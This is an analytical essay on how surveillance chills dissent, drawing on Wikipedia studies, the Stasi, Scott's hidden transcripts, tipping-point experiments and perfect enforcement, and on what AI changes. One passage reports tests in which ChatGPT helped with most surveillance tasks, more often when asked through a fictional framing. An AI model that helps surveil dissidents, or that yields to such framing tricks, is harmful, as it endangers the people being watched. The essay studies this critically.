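The best-known field study, Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), examined whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after learning how extensively the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored the internet. Newspapers began reporting this in June 2013, when they published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Penney, a legal scholar, used a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media to choose 48 articles, such as those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The articles had about 81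 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to views in the months before the revelations and another to views in the months after, and measured the gap between them.

Views of the Wikipedia articles fell immediately by more than 30 per cent. Excluding the article on Hamas, whose readership soared during two wars in Gaza, the fall was just under 25 per cent. Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its views that month, so fear of surveillance might explain the remaining 10 or so percentage points. That is twice the 5 per cent fall that Marthews and Tucker found in Google searches for sensitive terms. Views of articles about domestic security agencies, which fewer readers should worry about reading, showed no statistically significant drop.

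Penney also found that views of the terrorism articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month and afterwards shrank by about 26,000 a month, which suggests a lasting effect. This finding is less certain. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises the study's methods but points out that it counted only desktop views of the articles at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so the two trends aren't quite comparable. The security articles presumably lost desktop readers too, but their trend didn't change significantly, which is some evidence that the move to phones doesn't explain the decline in views of the terrorism articles.

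Reading about dirty bombs is legal and is not dissent. When Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid such topics if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the unlikely side. The model predicts almost no self-censorship when there is almost no prospect of punishment, so a fall of even 10 per cent suggests that people overestimate the danger or dislike being watched for other reasons.

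Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment, published in 2016, came closer to testing dissent. According to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, she wanted to know whether people with minority views still speak out when they know the government may be watching. She showed 255 Americans an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and asked how likely they were to comment on it, like it, share it or write their own post. About half had seen repeated reminders that the NSA monitors citizens online.

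The reminders made no significant difference on their own or in combination with holding a minority opinion. An effect appeared only when Stoycheff also considered whether people thought such surveillance was necessary. Among people who saw the reminders and thought it was, those who felt further from majority opinion were less willing to speak. This is weak evidence, because it rests on an interaction of three variables in a small sample and on what people said they would do. If the finding held up, it would matter a good deal under majority rule, where many people would approve of the surveillance and still be in the minority on some question.

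The evidence on long-run effects is stronger and comes from East Germany, where about one person in a hundred informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in the 1980s. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares counties on either side of district borders. Districts had almost no political power of their own, but each district's Stasi office ran its own surveillance, and some recruited many more informers than others. The comparison is therefore fairly close to one between similar places that differed mainly in how many people were spying.

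After German reunification, people in counties where the Stasi had spied more heavily trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less inclined to vote. An increase in spying of one standard deviation, which is over a third of the average level, lowered trust by a tenth of a standard deviation and monthly income by 84 euros. These effects are modest but lasted long after the Stasi had gone. They may not carry over to AI, because East Germans had to wonder which of their friends were reporting on them, and software can read messages without recruiting friends as informers.

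Surveillance can also provoke protest. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2021, corrected in 2024), Hager and Krakowski studied Upper Silesia in communist Poland and found more protests, but less sabotage, where the secret police had more officers. They suggest that being spied on made people angry, and that dissidents protested openly to prove they weren't informers. The correction addressed three errors, so the exact estimates call for some caution. The communist governments of East Germany and Poland both fell despite the Stasi and its Polish counterpart.

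Recent research has relied more on interviews and on surveys designed for people who may be afraid to answer openly. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who said surveillance made them hold back from speaking and from meeting others. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments in China, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them. Some respondents get a list that includes a sensitive statement, and comparing the average counts gives an estimate of how many people that statement applies to. The results suggest that fear of repression discourages about 40 per cent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the regime. This effect is much larger than any found among Wikipedia readers, but it reflects fear of prison as well as fear of being watched.

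The measured effects of surveillance alone are thus small to moderate, far short of the total silence in the model. But the American studies involved hardly any threat of punishment, and the Stasi could not see everything.

### What AI changes

The model treats dissent and punishment as burdens on the authority but assumes that surveillance takes no resources. That assumption is nearly right for surveillance by AI, though it would have been very odd for the Stasi.

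AI can make it much cheaper for a government to read its citizens' communications. If 50 million adults each write or say 2,000 words a day in messages and calls, they produce 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the government would need more than 800,000 full-time readers. In 2025, small commercial AI models could already read text for about ten cents per million tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), which puts the cost of reading everything at around $13,000 a day. Obtaining the messages would cost extra, and encryption can make that very hard.

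Governments have already automated some surveillance, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) collects reports of such systems. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and looks for behaviour that might signal unrest, and officials sometimes act on its uncertain results. Russia's Oculus project detects banned material online and monitors the people who share it. Democracies have also automated surveillance abroad. An NSA programme called SKYNET analysed the communication records of 55 million people to estimate who might have links to terrorism. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it traced to China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media.

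Hussain also tested how readily a chatbot would help with surveillance. In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT's public website gave substantive help with 33 of 55 tasks requested in plain language, and with 40 of another 55 requested through a fictional setting or similar trick. The tasks weren't a representative sample, and some could have had innocent purposes. Such help matters more to a small town or residents' association that wants to monitor people but has never had the expertise than to a large state, which has its own engineers.

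AI's ability to infer what people haven't disclosed may change surveillance more than its ability to read their writing cheaply. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models guess personal details, such as where someone lived and how much they earned, from that person's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, often based on clues the writer probably hadn't noticed leaving. Hussain's tests included requests to infer political beliefs and health from this sort of data.

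In the model, people protect themselves by saying less, because the authority reacts only to the dissent they express (a). An AI that can estimate the dissent they would like to express (δ) removes that protection. But punishing people for δ would be a poor way to deter them, because if silence is no safer than speech, a dissident may as well speak. An authority would get more from the estimates by using them to decide whom to persuade or whom to keep out of influential jobs. It could also estimate how bold people are, so it wouldn't need thousands of rounds of trial and error to find the penalty that silences everyone.

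The estimates would often be wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of those 50 million adults are committed dissidents, and a system correctly classifies 95 per cent of dissidents and 95 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 475,000 dissidents and almost 2.5 million other people. Once people realise this, they have a reason to avoid even looking like dissidents, and they may drop friends, books or hobbies that might get them flagged by mistake.

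Surveillance makes people censor themselves only if they know about it. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that Western governments had hidden their programmes, so Snowden and the press had frightened people into silence by revealing them. A majority that wanted to silence people would therefore publicise its surveillance, while one that wanted to catch offenders might hide it.

### When the majority does the watching

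The authority in the model could be a dictator or an elected government. People who don't want to dissent add nothing to either of its costs, so a government supported by 60 per cent of the country treats the other 40 per cent exactly as a dictator would. Popular support matters only through factors the model omits or holds fixed.

Supporters of the majority can add to official surveillance by reporting what they hear. Suppose ten people hear a remark, six of them side with the majority, and each of the six has a one in ten chance of reporting it. Official surveillance of 0.1 then has the same effect as surveillance of 0.52. In the example with a boldness of 2, the threshold for speaking out rises from 0.45 to 0.61 without the government installing any cameras. If the majority grows to 90 per cent, so that nine of the ten listeners belong to it, the threshold rises to 0.64.

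Neighbours can also punish each other without reporting anything, by ending a friendship or taking their business elsewhere. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, notes that debate about free speech has widened from threats by the state to include threats from society. Gibson (2025), in *Self-censorship and the ‘spiral of silence’*, connects Americans' growing reluctance to talk about politics with polarisation and falling trust in each other. His earlier work with Joseph Sutherland reported that in 1954, during the McCarthy era, 13 per cent of Americans felt less free to speak their minds than they used to, and that 40 per cent did by 2019. The American government was surely more repressive in 1954, so fear of the state is unlikely to explain the increase.

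Dissenters may also be less bold under majority rule, because the vote has already shown them that most people disagree. Under a dictator they can hope that most people secretly agree with them, and sometimes they are right, since people hide their real preferences. Punishing dissent is probably also easier under majority rule because fewer people will object, which weakens the only factor that makes early resistance effective in the model.

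Chilling effects also push people towards agreement. *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech*, an essay on Schneier's website, argues that frightened people adopt the speech and conduct that seem safe, which can change a society without a popular mandate. An elected majority already has a mandate, and this conformity would make the mandate look larger than it is.

A majority might well vote for such surveillance. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, only 40 per cent of Americans accepted government monitoring of ordinary citizens, but more than 80 per cent accepted it for people suspected of terrorism. Many people evidently support surveillance when they expect it to target others. Members of a settled majority are often right to expect this, and they also have a large say in who counts as a suspect.

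Support for surveillance is higher in China. Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users there in 2018 and found that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, which rate people and businesses on their conduct, while 1 per cent disapproved. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) found that 67 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition technology, compared with about half in Britain and the United States and 38 per cent in Germany. Some of the approval in China may reflect self-censorship. When Carter and colleagues asked Chinese citizens directly, more than 90 per cent said they supported the Communist Party, but in the list experiments support was between 50 and 70 per cent. But even if self-censorship inflated approval of social credit by 30 points, half the respondents would still be in favour.

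Public support for state surveillance depends partly on what people know about it. In a study of 750 Chinese students, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told some of them how the state could use social credit for repression, and those students supported the system significantly less. Telling students that the system helps to keep order did not raise support. A majority elsewhere might also change its mind if it learned how its government uses surveillance, but it would have to learn this from critics, who have reason to fear speaking out while the state can watch them.

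## Private spaces, concealed opinions and sudden change

People who are afraid to criticise in public usually still do so in private. The political scientist James C. Scott studied this among slaves, serfs, peasants and other subordinate groups in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*. He uses "public transcript" for what passes openly between these groups and those with power over them, most of it deferential. The "hidden transcript" is what they say to each other when nobody powerful can hear. As *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) explains, Scott thinks outsiders who see only the deference wrongly conclude that subordinates accept their place.

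### Where people learn that others agree

*Thought Provokers* quotes Scott's view that people speak most freely in a place that the powerful can hardly watch or control, where everyone present is a close confidant who has suffered the same domination. A refuge therefore has to bring like-minded people together as well as hide them. If 5 per cent of people hold a view and everyone is paired at random, both members will hold it in only one pair in 400, and neither can safely ask the other.

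In the slave quarters of the American South, slaves could say things they had to hold back in front of their masters. Some held secret religious meetings in the woods, in places known as hush arbors, and hung up wet quilts to muffle the sound. Slaves also disciplined one another. They admired a successful theft from the master and despised anyone who reported one, and an informer still had to live among them.

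Soviet dissidents had no such place, so they relied on chains of friends. Readers typed out banned writing with carbon paper and passed the copies on, a practice called samizdat. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typescript that began reporting arrests and trials in 1968, told readers with news to give it to whoever had handed them their copy. That person would pass it to the one who had supplied theirs, and so on back to the editors. It warned readers not to trace the chain themselves, because others would take them for police informers.

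Gay bars were much less private, since anyone could walk in and police often visited, but they brought people together very effectively. José Sarria, who sang at the Black Cat in San Francisco in the 1950s, used his act to urge gay customers to stand up for themselves. In 1961 he ran for the city's board of supervisors as an openly gay man. He lost, but more than 5,000 people voted for him, which gave gay residents some idea of their numbers.

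Most of the groups Scott studied outnumbered the people who ruled them. A minority under majority rule has fewer places where everyone present can trust each other, because its members' neighbours, colleagues and relatives often belong to the majority.

### Does grumbling replace action?

Private complaint might help the powerful. The sociologist Barrington Moore wrote that even fantasies of revenge can preserve domination by using up energy in harmless talk. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, thought the holidays that masters allowed their slaves worked as safety valves. On this view, a shrewd government would leave private spaces alone, because closing them would risk revolt.

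Scott replies, in a chapter reposted online as Claustrophobia Collective's *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups* (2009), that most psychological experiments find that people treated unjustly stay angry unless they can directly hurt the person who wronged them, and that aggressive fantasies make real aggression more likely. Many revolts also began during carnivals, which would be surprising if carnivals drained anger away. But he concedes that nobody has made the historical comparison between rulers who allowed such outlets and otherwise similar rulers who didn't, which would settle the matter. That comparison would also have to separate the effect of mocking the lord from the effect of free food and a day off.

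His other reply is that people who complain together also act together. Villagers in eighteenth-century England believed they had customary rights in the forests, and kept hunting and gathering wood there after landowners forbade it. When a blacksmith was accused of breaking down the dam of a new fishpond, the prosecution could find no one within five miles to testify against him. In *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, Scott describes something similar in Malaysia, where he did fieldwork. Farmers who thought the official Islamic tithe unfair hid fields from the collectors and delivered damp rice mixed with stones. The state received less than a fifth of what the law required, and there was never a protest.

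Scott explains that the Malaysian government could have collected more of the tithe but held back because it needed the votes of rural Muslims. The case is less encouraging for a minority than it looks, because a settled majority of 60 per cent doesn't need the votes of the other 40 per cent.

A reader's comment under *Analyzing peasant consciousness* raises another objection. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that Scott saw too much resistance in small acts like these, and that peasants may settle for them because they believe their exploitation is inevitable. This seems fair, but resigned people may still act when an opportunity comes. According to Scott, one might arise when someone angry or careless says a little more than the rules allow. If nobody punishes them, others say it too and the limit moves. Scott thinks the American civil rights movement of the 1960s is hard to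 understand without the earlier private conversations among students, clergymen and their congregations.

### Ten people and a protest

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of how such openings spread. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, which makes two protesters, enough for the next person to join, and soon all ten are protesting. If the first person's threshold were 1 instead of 0, everyone would be waiting for somebody else and nobody would protest. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a pollster would struggle to tell the two groups apart.

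An authority can therefore stop all ten from protesting by silencing the right person. Silencing the person with a threshold of 0 leaves no protesters, while silencing the person with a threshold of 6 leaves six. Choosing at random would leave 4.5 protesters on average. An AI that could estimate people's boldness from their messages would let the authority choose whom to silence on that basis instead.

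The example is unusually fragile because each person's threshold is exactly met. Suppose instead that ten out of 100 people will protest regardless. Another ten will join when they see five protesters, ten more when they see 15, and so on up to 85. Silencing one person, or even five, no longer prevents a mass protest. Silencing six of the first ten still prevents it, because the remaining four are too few to bring in anyone else. The ninety people who would have joined stay at home, and the authority hasn't had to change their minds or threaten them.

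Surveillance could also leave the boldest people protesting alone, by raising the thresholds at which others would join them. In the model of self-censorship by Daymude and colleagues, strong dissenters often carry on under surveillance while more moderate ones fall silent.

In the critical essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) notes how popular cascade models became as explanations of the Arab uprisings. These models call for caution partly because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so one can fit a set of them to almost any uprising afterwards. Real people also see only part of the crowd, and they care who is in it.

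### Opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran explained why such changes take everyone by surprise. He used the term preference falsification for publicly stating a preference one does not privately hold. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable but collapse after a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

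Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that East Europeans had hidden their hostility to these governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. In Leipzig, people had been meeting for years at Monday prayers for peace in St Nicholas Church, which gave them some shelter, though the Stasi attended too. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through the city. The security forces did not shoot, and far larger crowds marched in the following weeks.

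The decision not to shoot the Leipzig marchers may have mattered as much as people's hidden opinions. Soviet troops had crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and the Chinese government had killed protesters in Beijing four months before the Leipzig march. Kuran's theory explains how a crowd can grow quickly, but the crowd can succeed only if the government is unwilling or unable to stop it.

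Preference falsification continues after a revolution. After 1989 many former supporters of the old governments had good reason to say they had always opposed them.

### How large a minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a determined minority can overturn a convention that everyone else follows. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of participants saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name.

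The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of members, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up a quarter or more, between 72 and 100 per cent were. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one comparison, a group that failed and a group that succeeded differed by a single confederate.

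The result is striking but easy to over-interpret. Participants had no reason to care what a face was called, and nobody punished the confederates or tried to win them over. Centola and colleagues stress that the threshold of a quarter is not universal. When people in their simulations favoured the established convention, the minority needed to be only marginally larger to overturn it. But that simulated bias was mild, much weaker than a belief that the new practice is a sin.

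The confederates not only agreed with each other but also acted on the new convention every time, whatever the consequences for them. People who hold a view only in private don't do this, even if they make up a quarter of the country, and surveillance makes it harder for them to do so.

In the later laboratory study *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) tested groups whose members were penalized for breaking a norm. They gradually changed participants' preferences until the group would have gained by dropping the norm. A threshold model correctly predicted almost every group's outcome. Even when members chose the penalty themselves, many groups set it so high that the harmful norm persisted. Groups did better when something helped members see that they would all benefit from the change.

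Governments can use committed minorities too. Centola and colleagues mention the "50 Cent Party", people whom the Chinese government rewards for steering online discussion towards national pride and away from grievances. Software that posts as thousands of people would be a cheaper way to supply the quarter of a group needed to change its convention.

### Majorities that exist only in public

If people hide their opinions, an AI may serve a majority that does not exist. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes a case in which most people misjudged what others thought. In October 2017, the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average man knew half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside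 the home. The researchers offered a prize for the closest guess of how many others in the room agreed, and the average guess was 63 per cent.

The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their session. All the men chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the men told the figure said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The difference in the wives' employment was small and not statistically significant.

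Some men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so a national survey of about 1,500 men included a list experiment, like those Carter and colleagues ran in China. The experiment put support at 80 per cent, almost the same as the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

In a further survey, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for men who discussed it very often. Bursztyn and colleagues note that the lack of discussion may cause the error or result from it, since a man who thinks his friends are conservative may avoid the subject.

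The men in the Saudi study still guessed that most men agreed, at 63 per cent, so it is not quite a case of an imaginary majority. But in the follow-up calls, uninformed men put support among their neighbours at only 44 per cent on average, mistaking the true majority for a minority. The answer also depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students in Riyadh that largely reproduced the result but found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. A man may think that women should be free to work and also that his own children would suffer if their mother did.

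An AI that relied on what people say openly could mistake a minority view for the majority view. If 55 of every 100 people privately oppose a ban on assisted dying, but 15 of them say in public that they support it, the AI will count 60 in favour and enforce a ban that most people reject. Publishing that figure would make things worse, because some of the 40 open opponents would think they were outnumbered and start hiding their views too. A secret ballot largely avoids this problem, provided that voters believe it is secret. But ballots are held only occasionally, and an AI that settles thousands of small questions might well rely on everyday speech and conduct instead. In the national Saudi survey, only 4 per cent of the men had a wife working outside the home, so an AI that judged by conduct would have concluded that almost none of them approved of it.

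### Could an AI reveal the real majority?

The same technology might do the opposite. An AI that could estimate private opinion accurately could tell a whole country that most people reject the ban, much as the researchers told people in a Riyadh hotel room what the others there privately thought. People who had thought they were alone in rejecting it would learn that they weren't, and opinion expressed in public could then change very fast.

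How much privacy people lose depends on the method. A list experiment estimates the opinion of a group and, in most cases, leaves each person's answer unknown. An AI that infers opinions from messages has to read the messages, and it produces an estimate for every individual as well as the total. A government that wanted to stop the change could use those estimates to find the six people in a hundred whom it needed to silence. It could also withhold the total, and a government that gained power from an apparent majority would have the most reason to do so.

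A minority would prefer that some hidden opinions stay hidden. Shortly before the 2016 US election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin told some participants that Donald Trump was very likely to win in their state, which made them more willing to donate publicly to an anti-immigrant organisation. Preference falsification protects unpopular groups as well as unpopular governments, so an AI that revealed what most people really think could make life worse for immigrants in one country and make it easier for women to work in another.

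### Thinking aloud to a machine that keeps records

Many people now tell AI assistants things they would hesitate to tell a friend. These conversations meet neither of Scott's conditions for a private space, though they can feel private. The company usually keeps a record, at least for a time, and a court or government may be able to obtain it. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The case did not concern dissent, but the order covered users who had pressed delete and reasonably assumed their conversations were gone.

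Scott wrote that quiet resistance is designed to leave few traces, with no membership lists to investigate and no leaders to round up. People who draft their complaints with an assistant leave a dated record before they have done anything, and that record may outlast the government they wrote it under. Daymude and colleagues cite a study which found that some Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted their accounts or old posts after the new national security law. Users can't always delete a company's copy of their conversations with an assistant.

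Disguised wording may still offer some protection even when software can decode it. Arsonists in eighteenth-century France threatened rich farmers with phrases such as "I will light your pipe". Everyone understood the threat, but the wording let the writer deny it. Decoding software would do little harm to people who rely on this deniability, but more to people who rely on the authorities not noticing, and to anyone whose government punishes on suspicion.

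People can also confide in an assistant, but it shares none of their experience and has no acquaintances in their position. Two slaves who grumbled to each other both learned that someone agreed with them, whereas two neighbours who each complain to an assistant about the assisted-dying ban learn nothing about each other. The safety-valve objection is therefore stronger here than it was against Scott, who could answer that people who complain together go on to protect each other and act together. A person who complains to a machine has nobody to act with. It is unclear whether people would then talk less to their friends, since some might rehearse an argument with an assistant and feel braver about raising it at dinner.

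A model that ran on the user's own computer and kept no log would solve most of the surveillance problem, but the user still wouldn't learn from it that a neighbour agreed with them.

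## Enforcement without lapses or refusals

Neighbours who discover that they both oppose a law may then break it, and other people may learn from the result. Moxie Marlinspike, a developer of privacy software, argued in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) that some laws would probably never have changed if nobody had broken them. He noted that Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, although its sodomy law had lasted until 2001, and that Washington and Colorado had just legalised cannabis. If the police had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s, how could voters have decided to allow cannabis when nobody had ever used it, or same-sex marriage when nobody had ever seen a same-sex relationship?

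Schneier endorsed the argument in *The Value of Breaking the Law* (2013). His *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) described the change in stages, starting with private experiments, followed by a counterculture and eventually a political movement.

The argument has three premises: people accept a practice only after seeing examples of it, those examples required someone to break the law, and people could break the law only because enforcement had gaps. All three are true of some changes and false of others.

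### Does acceptance depend on law-breaking?

Some people accept a practice because of an argument. A reader could have followed Bentham's defence of sex between men without ever meeting a gay couple. Marlinspike doubts that talk is enough, because people can want only what they know. Fiction might show them what they haven't seen, but novelists often draw on people who break the law. E. M. Forster began *Maurice*, a novel that gives two men a happy ending, after visiting the writer Edward Carpenter, who lived with another man. Forster finished a draft in 1914 but didn't dare publish it, and it appeared only in 1971, after his death.

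People can also learn from legal examples, whether abroad or in their own past. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested trying things out in another country. France stopped treating sodomy as a crime in 1791, English law never banned sex between women, and the Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples twelve years before Minnesota did. American states began to ban cannabis only in the 1910s, so Colorado and Washington would have had decades of legal use to look back on even if policing had been perfect from the 1850s. If people could read about other countries and remember their own past, perfect enforcement might have delayed legalization in these states without preventing it.

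Schneier also thinks that Prohibition might have lasted to this day if the government had had modern surveillance. Enforcement had visibly failed, which gave opponents an argument for repeal. Calo (2010), in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, recalls that a presidential commission concluded in 1931 that the government could not stop everyone from drinking. Perfect enforcement would have deprived opponents of that argument and of the gangsters who were evidence for it. It could not have worked by depriving people of examples of legal drinking, since most American adults in 1933 could remember drinking legally.

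Assisted dying fits the argument fairly well. In 1971 a Dutch doctor, Geertruida Postma, gave her ailing mother a fatal injection of morphine. A court convicted her in 1973 but imposed only a one-week suspended sentence, and other doctors publicly admitted having done the same. Over the following decades judges and prosecutors spared doctors who met certain conditions, and a law allowing the practice took effect in 2002. The police knew what Postma had done, so the lapse in enforcement was in punishment rather than detection.

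A majority also doesn't need to prevent every violation. Bambauer (2012) points out that internet censorship works even when people can evade it, because few use the tools to do so, and using them attracts attention. Similarly, a few undetected assisted deaths would do little to change opinion if nobody dared talk about them.

### Punishing a breach and preventing it

Perfect enforcement could mean that the police catch everyone who breaks a law, or that nobody is able to break it. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes the first possibility through "the Watcher", an imaginary machine that immediately reports the culprit in virtually every crime. According to *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, the US government could detect every offence without violating the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, if its devices revealed contraband without examining anything innocent.

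Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) examines the second possibility. Ordinary criminal law forbids an act, whereas what Rich calls an impossibility structure prevents it, as when a car won't start for a drunk driver.

The difference between preventing a breach and punishing it matters because dissenters who are punished can challenge the law in court. Richard and Mildred Loving challenged Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after a court convicted them of breaking it, and John Lawrence and Tyron Garner did the same with Texas's sodomy law. If the states had prevented every breach, there would have been no defendants and so no cases. Weak enforcement can also block a challenge. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, largely because the state had almost never enforced it. Estelle Griswold then helped open a birth control clinic,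 the police arrested her, and in 1965 the Court struck down the ban. If Connecticut had punished every breach, that challenge would probably have come sooner.

Calo's example of prevention is Rosa Parks, who in 1955 refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. If design had made the offence impossible, he writes, she would never have got to the front of the bus. In fact she was sitting further back, in a row that black passengers could use until white passengers needed it. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, draws on this detail in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. The driver told Parks to move because he hadn't foreseen how many white passengers would board. A bus company with better data could have assigned seats in advance, and Parks would have had no order to refuse.

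People may not notice this kind of prevention. In the transcript of a 2013 talk about *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Morozov and Myers discuss computerised glasses that could black out fatty dishes on a menu when the wearer had already eaten too much fat. Rich warns that people may not realise that an option is missing, or that the government removed it, and so may never complain. In the country that bans assisted dying, pharmacy software could block the release of a lethal combination of drugs, and newspapers would then have no trial of a grieving husband to report.

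Rules could also differ from person to person. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) discusses a proposal for AI to set a speed limit for each driver, such as 51.2 miles per hour for someone with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. He fears that citizens who didn't know each other's rules would lose solidarity. He also quotes *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, in which Mulligan (2008) wrote that perfect enforcement would make it harder for a society to build momentum against unjust laws.

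The legal scholar Roger Brownsword raises a different objection, that people who cannot do wrong lose the chance to choose what is right. This objection applies even to good laws, though few people would want murder to remain possible just so that others could choose not to commit it.

Prevention also has practical limits. Rich expects determined people to find ways round any such system. Software can withhold a drug much more easily than it can stop two people from sleeping together, so detection would remain the greater threat to much private conduct.

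### People who would not carry out the law

A government that detects a breach still needs people to act on it. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, notes that mass surveillance and control used to require police willing to plant bugs and carry out raids, along with help from landlords, banks and employers. Any of them could refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. When a manufacturer can change or disable a device remotely, the government needs far fewer people to cooperate.

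The US Congress tried to rely less on reluctant citizens when it passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. The Act denied a jury to people accused of escaping slavery and gave the decision to commissioners, who received ten dollars for sending someone back and five for releasing them. According to the historian Stanley Campbell, about four in five cases that reached a federal tribunal ended in a return to slavery.

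But those who helped fugitives still had a right to a jury. In February 1851 a crowd of black Bostonians rushed a courtroom and freed Shadrach Minkins, who escaped to Canada. Federal prosecutors charged several men over the rescue but convicted none of them. Richard Henry Dana, a defence lawyer in these cases, later said he had met a juror who had held out against conviction and had driven Minkins on part of his escape.

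A jury that must be unanimous gives a minority power it lacks in an election. Suppose that jurors are a random sample of the public and that everyone who opposes the assisted-dying ban refuses to convict. If 40 per cent of people oppose the ban, the chance of drawing twelve jurors who all support it is 0.6 to the twelfth power, or about 0.2 per cent. The chance is about 7 per cent if 20 per cent oppose the ban, and 54 per cent if 5 per cent do. An AI that followed the majority would convict in every case. Real juries protect minorities less than in this example, because many people follow a judge's instructions whatever they think of the law, and prosecutors can exclude some opponents or try again after a deadlock.

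Officials can also let a law lapse by no longer enforcing it. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, notes that many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many later repealed them. He compares breaches of the law to genetic mutations, since most do no good, but without them a legal system has less variation from which to develop.

The most dramatic refusals come from soldiers. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on a crowd one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Campaigns did much better when members of the security forces changed sides.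 Sharon Nepstad compared three nonviolent uprisings that succeeded with three that failed, and also concluded that defections mattered a great deal.

These studies can't fully separate cause from effect, because soldiers may change sides when they see that a campaign is winning. One refusal is often not enough to stop an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, and other officers carried out the order.

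This safeguard is probably also weaker for minorities. Soldiers may see people like their own families in an enormous crowd, but those drawn from a majority of 60 per cent may feel little sympathy for a small and unpopular group.

### What discretion has also protected

Jurors and officials have used their power to refuse enforcement to protect murderers as well as fugitives. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old black boy. The men then described the killing to a magazine, knowing that the state could not try them for the murder again. Across the South, sheriffs and juries had let lynch mobs go unpunished for decades. Their discretion served the local white majority, and strict enforcement would have protected the minority.

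Police discretion has similar problems. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in 2013 that black Americans were nearly four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing cannabis, although the two groups used it at about the same rate. Gaps in enforcement gave white users most of the freedom that Marlinspike values. He acknowledges that when everyone breaks some obscure law, those in power can punish anyone they like. Zittrain concedes that traffic cameras may be fairer than police officers because drivers can't get special treatment for their race, wealth or gender.

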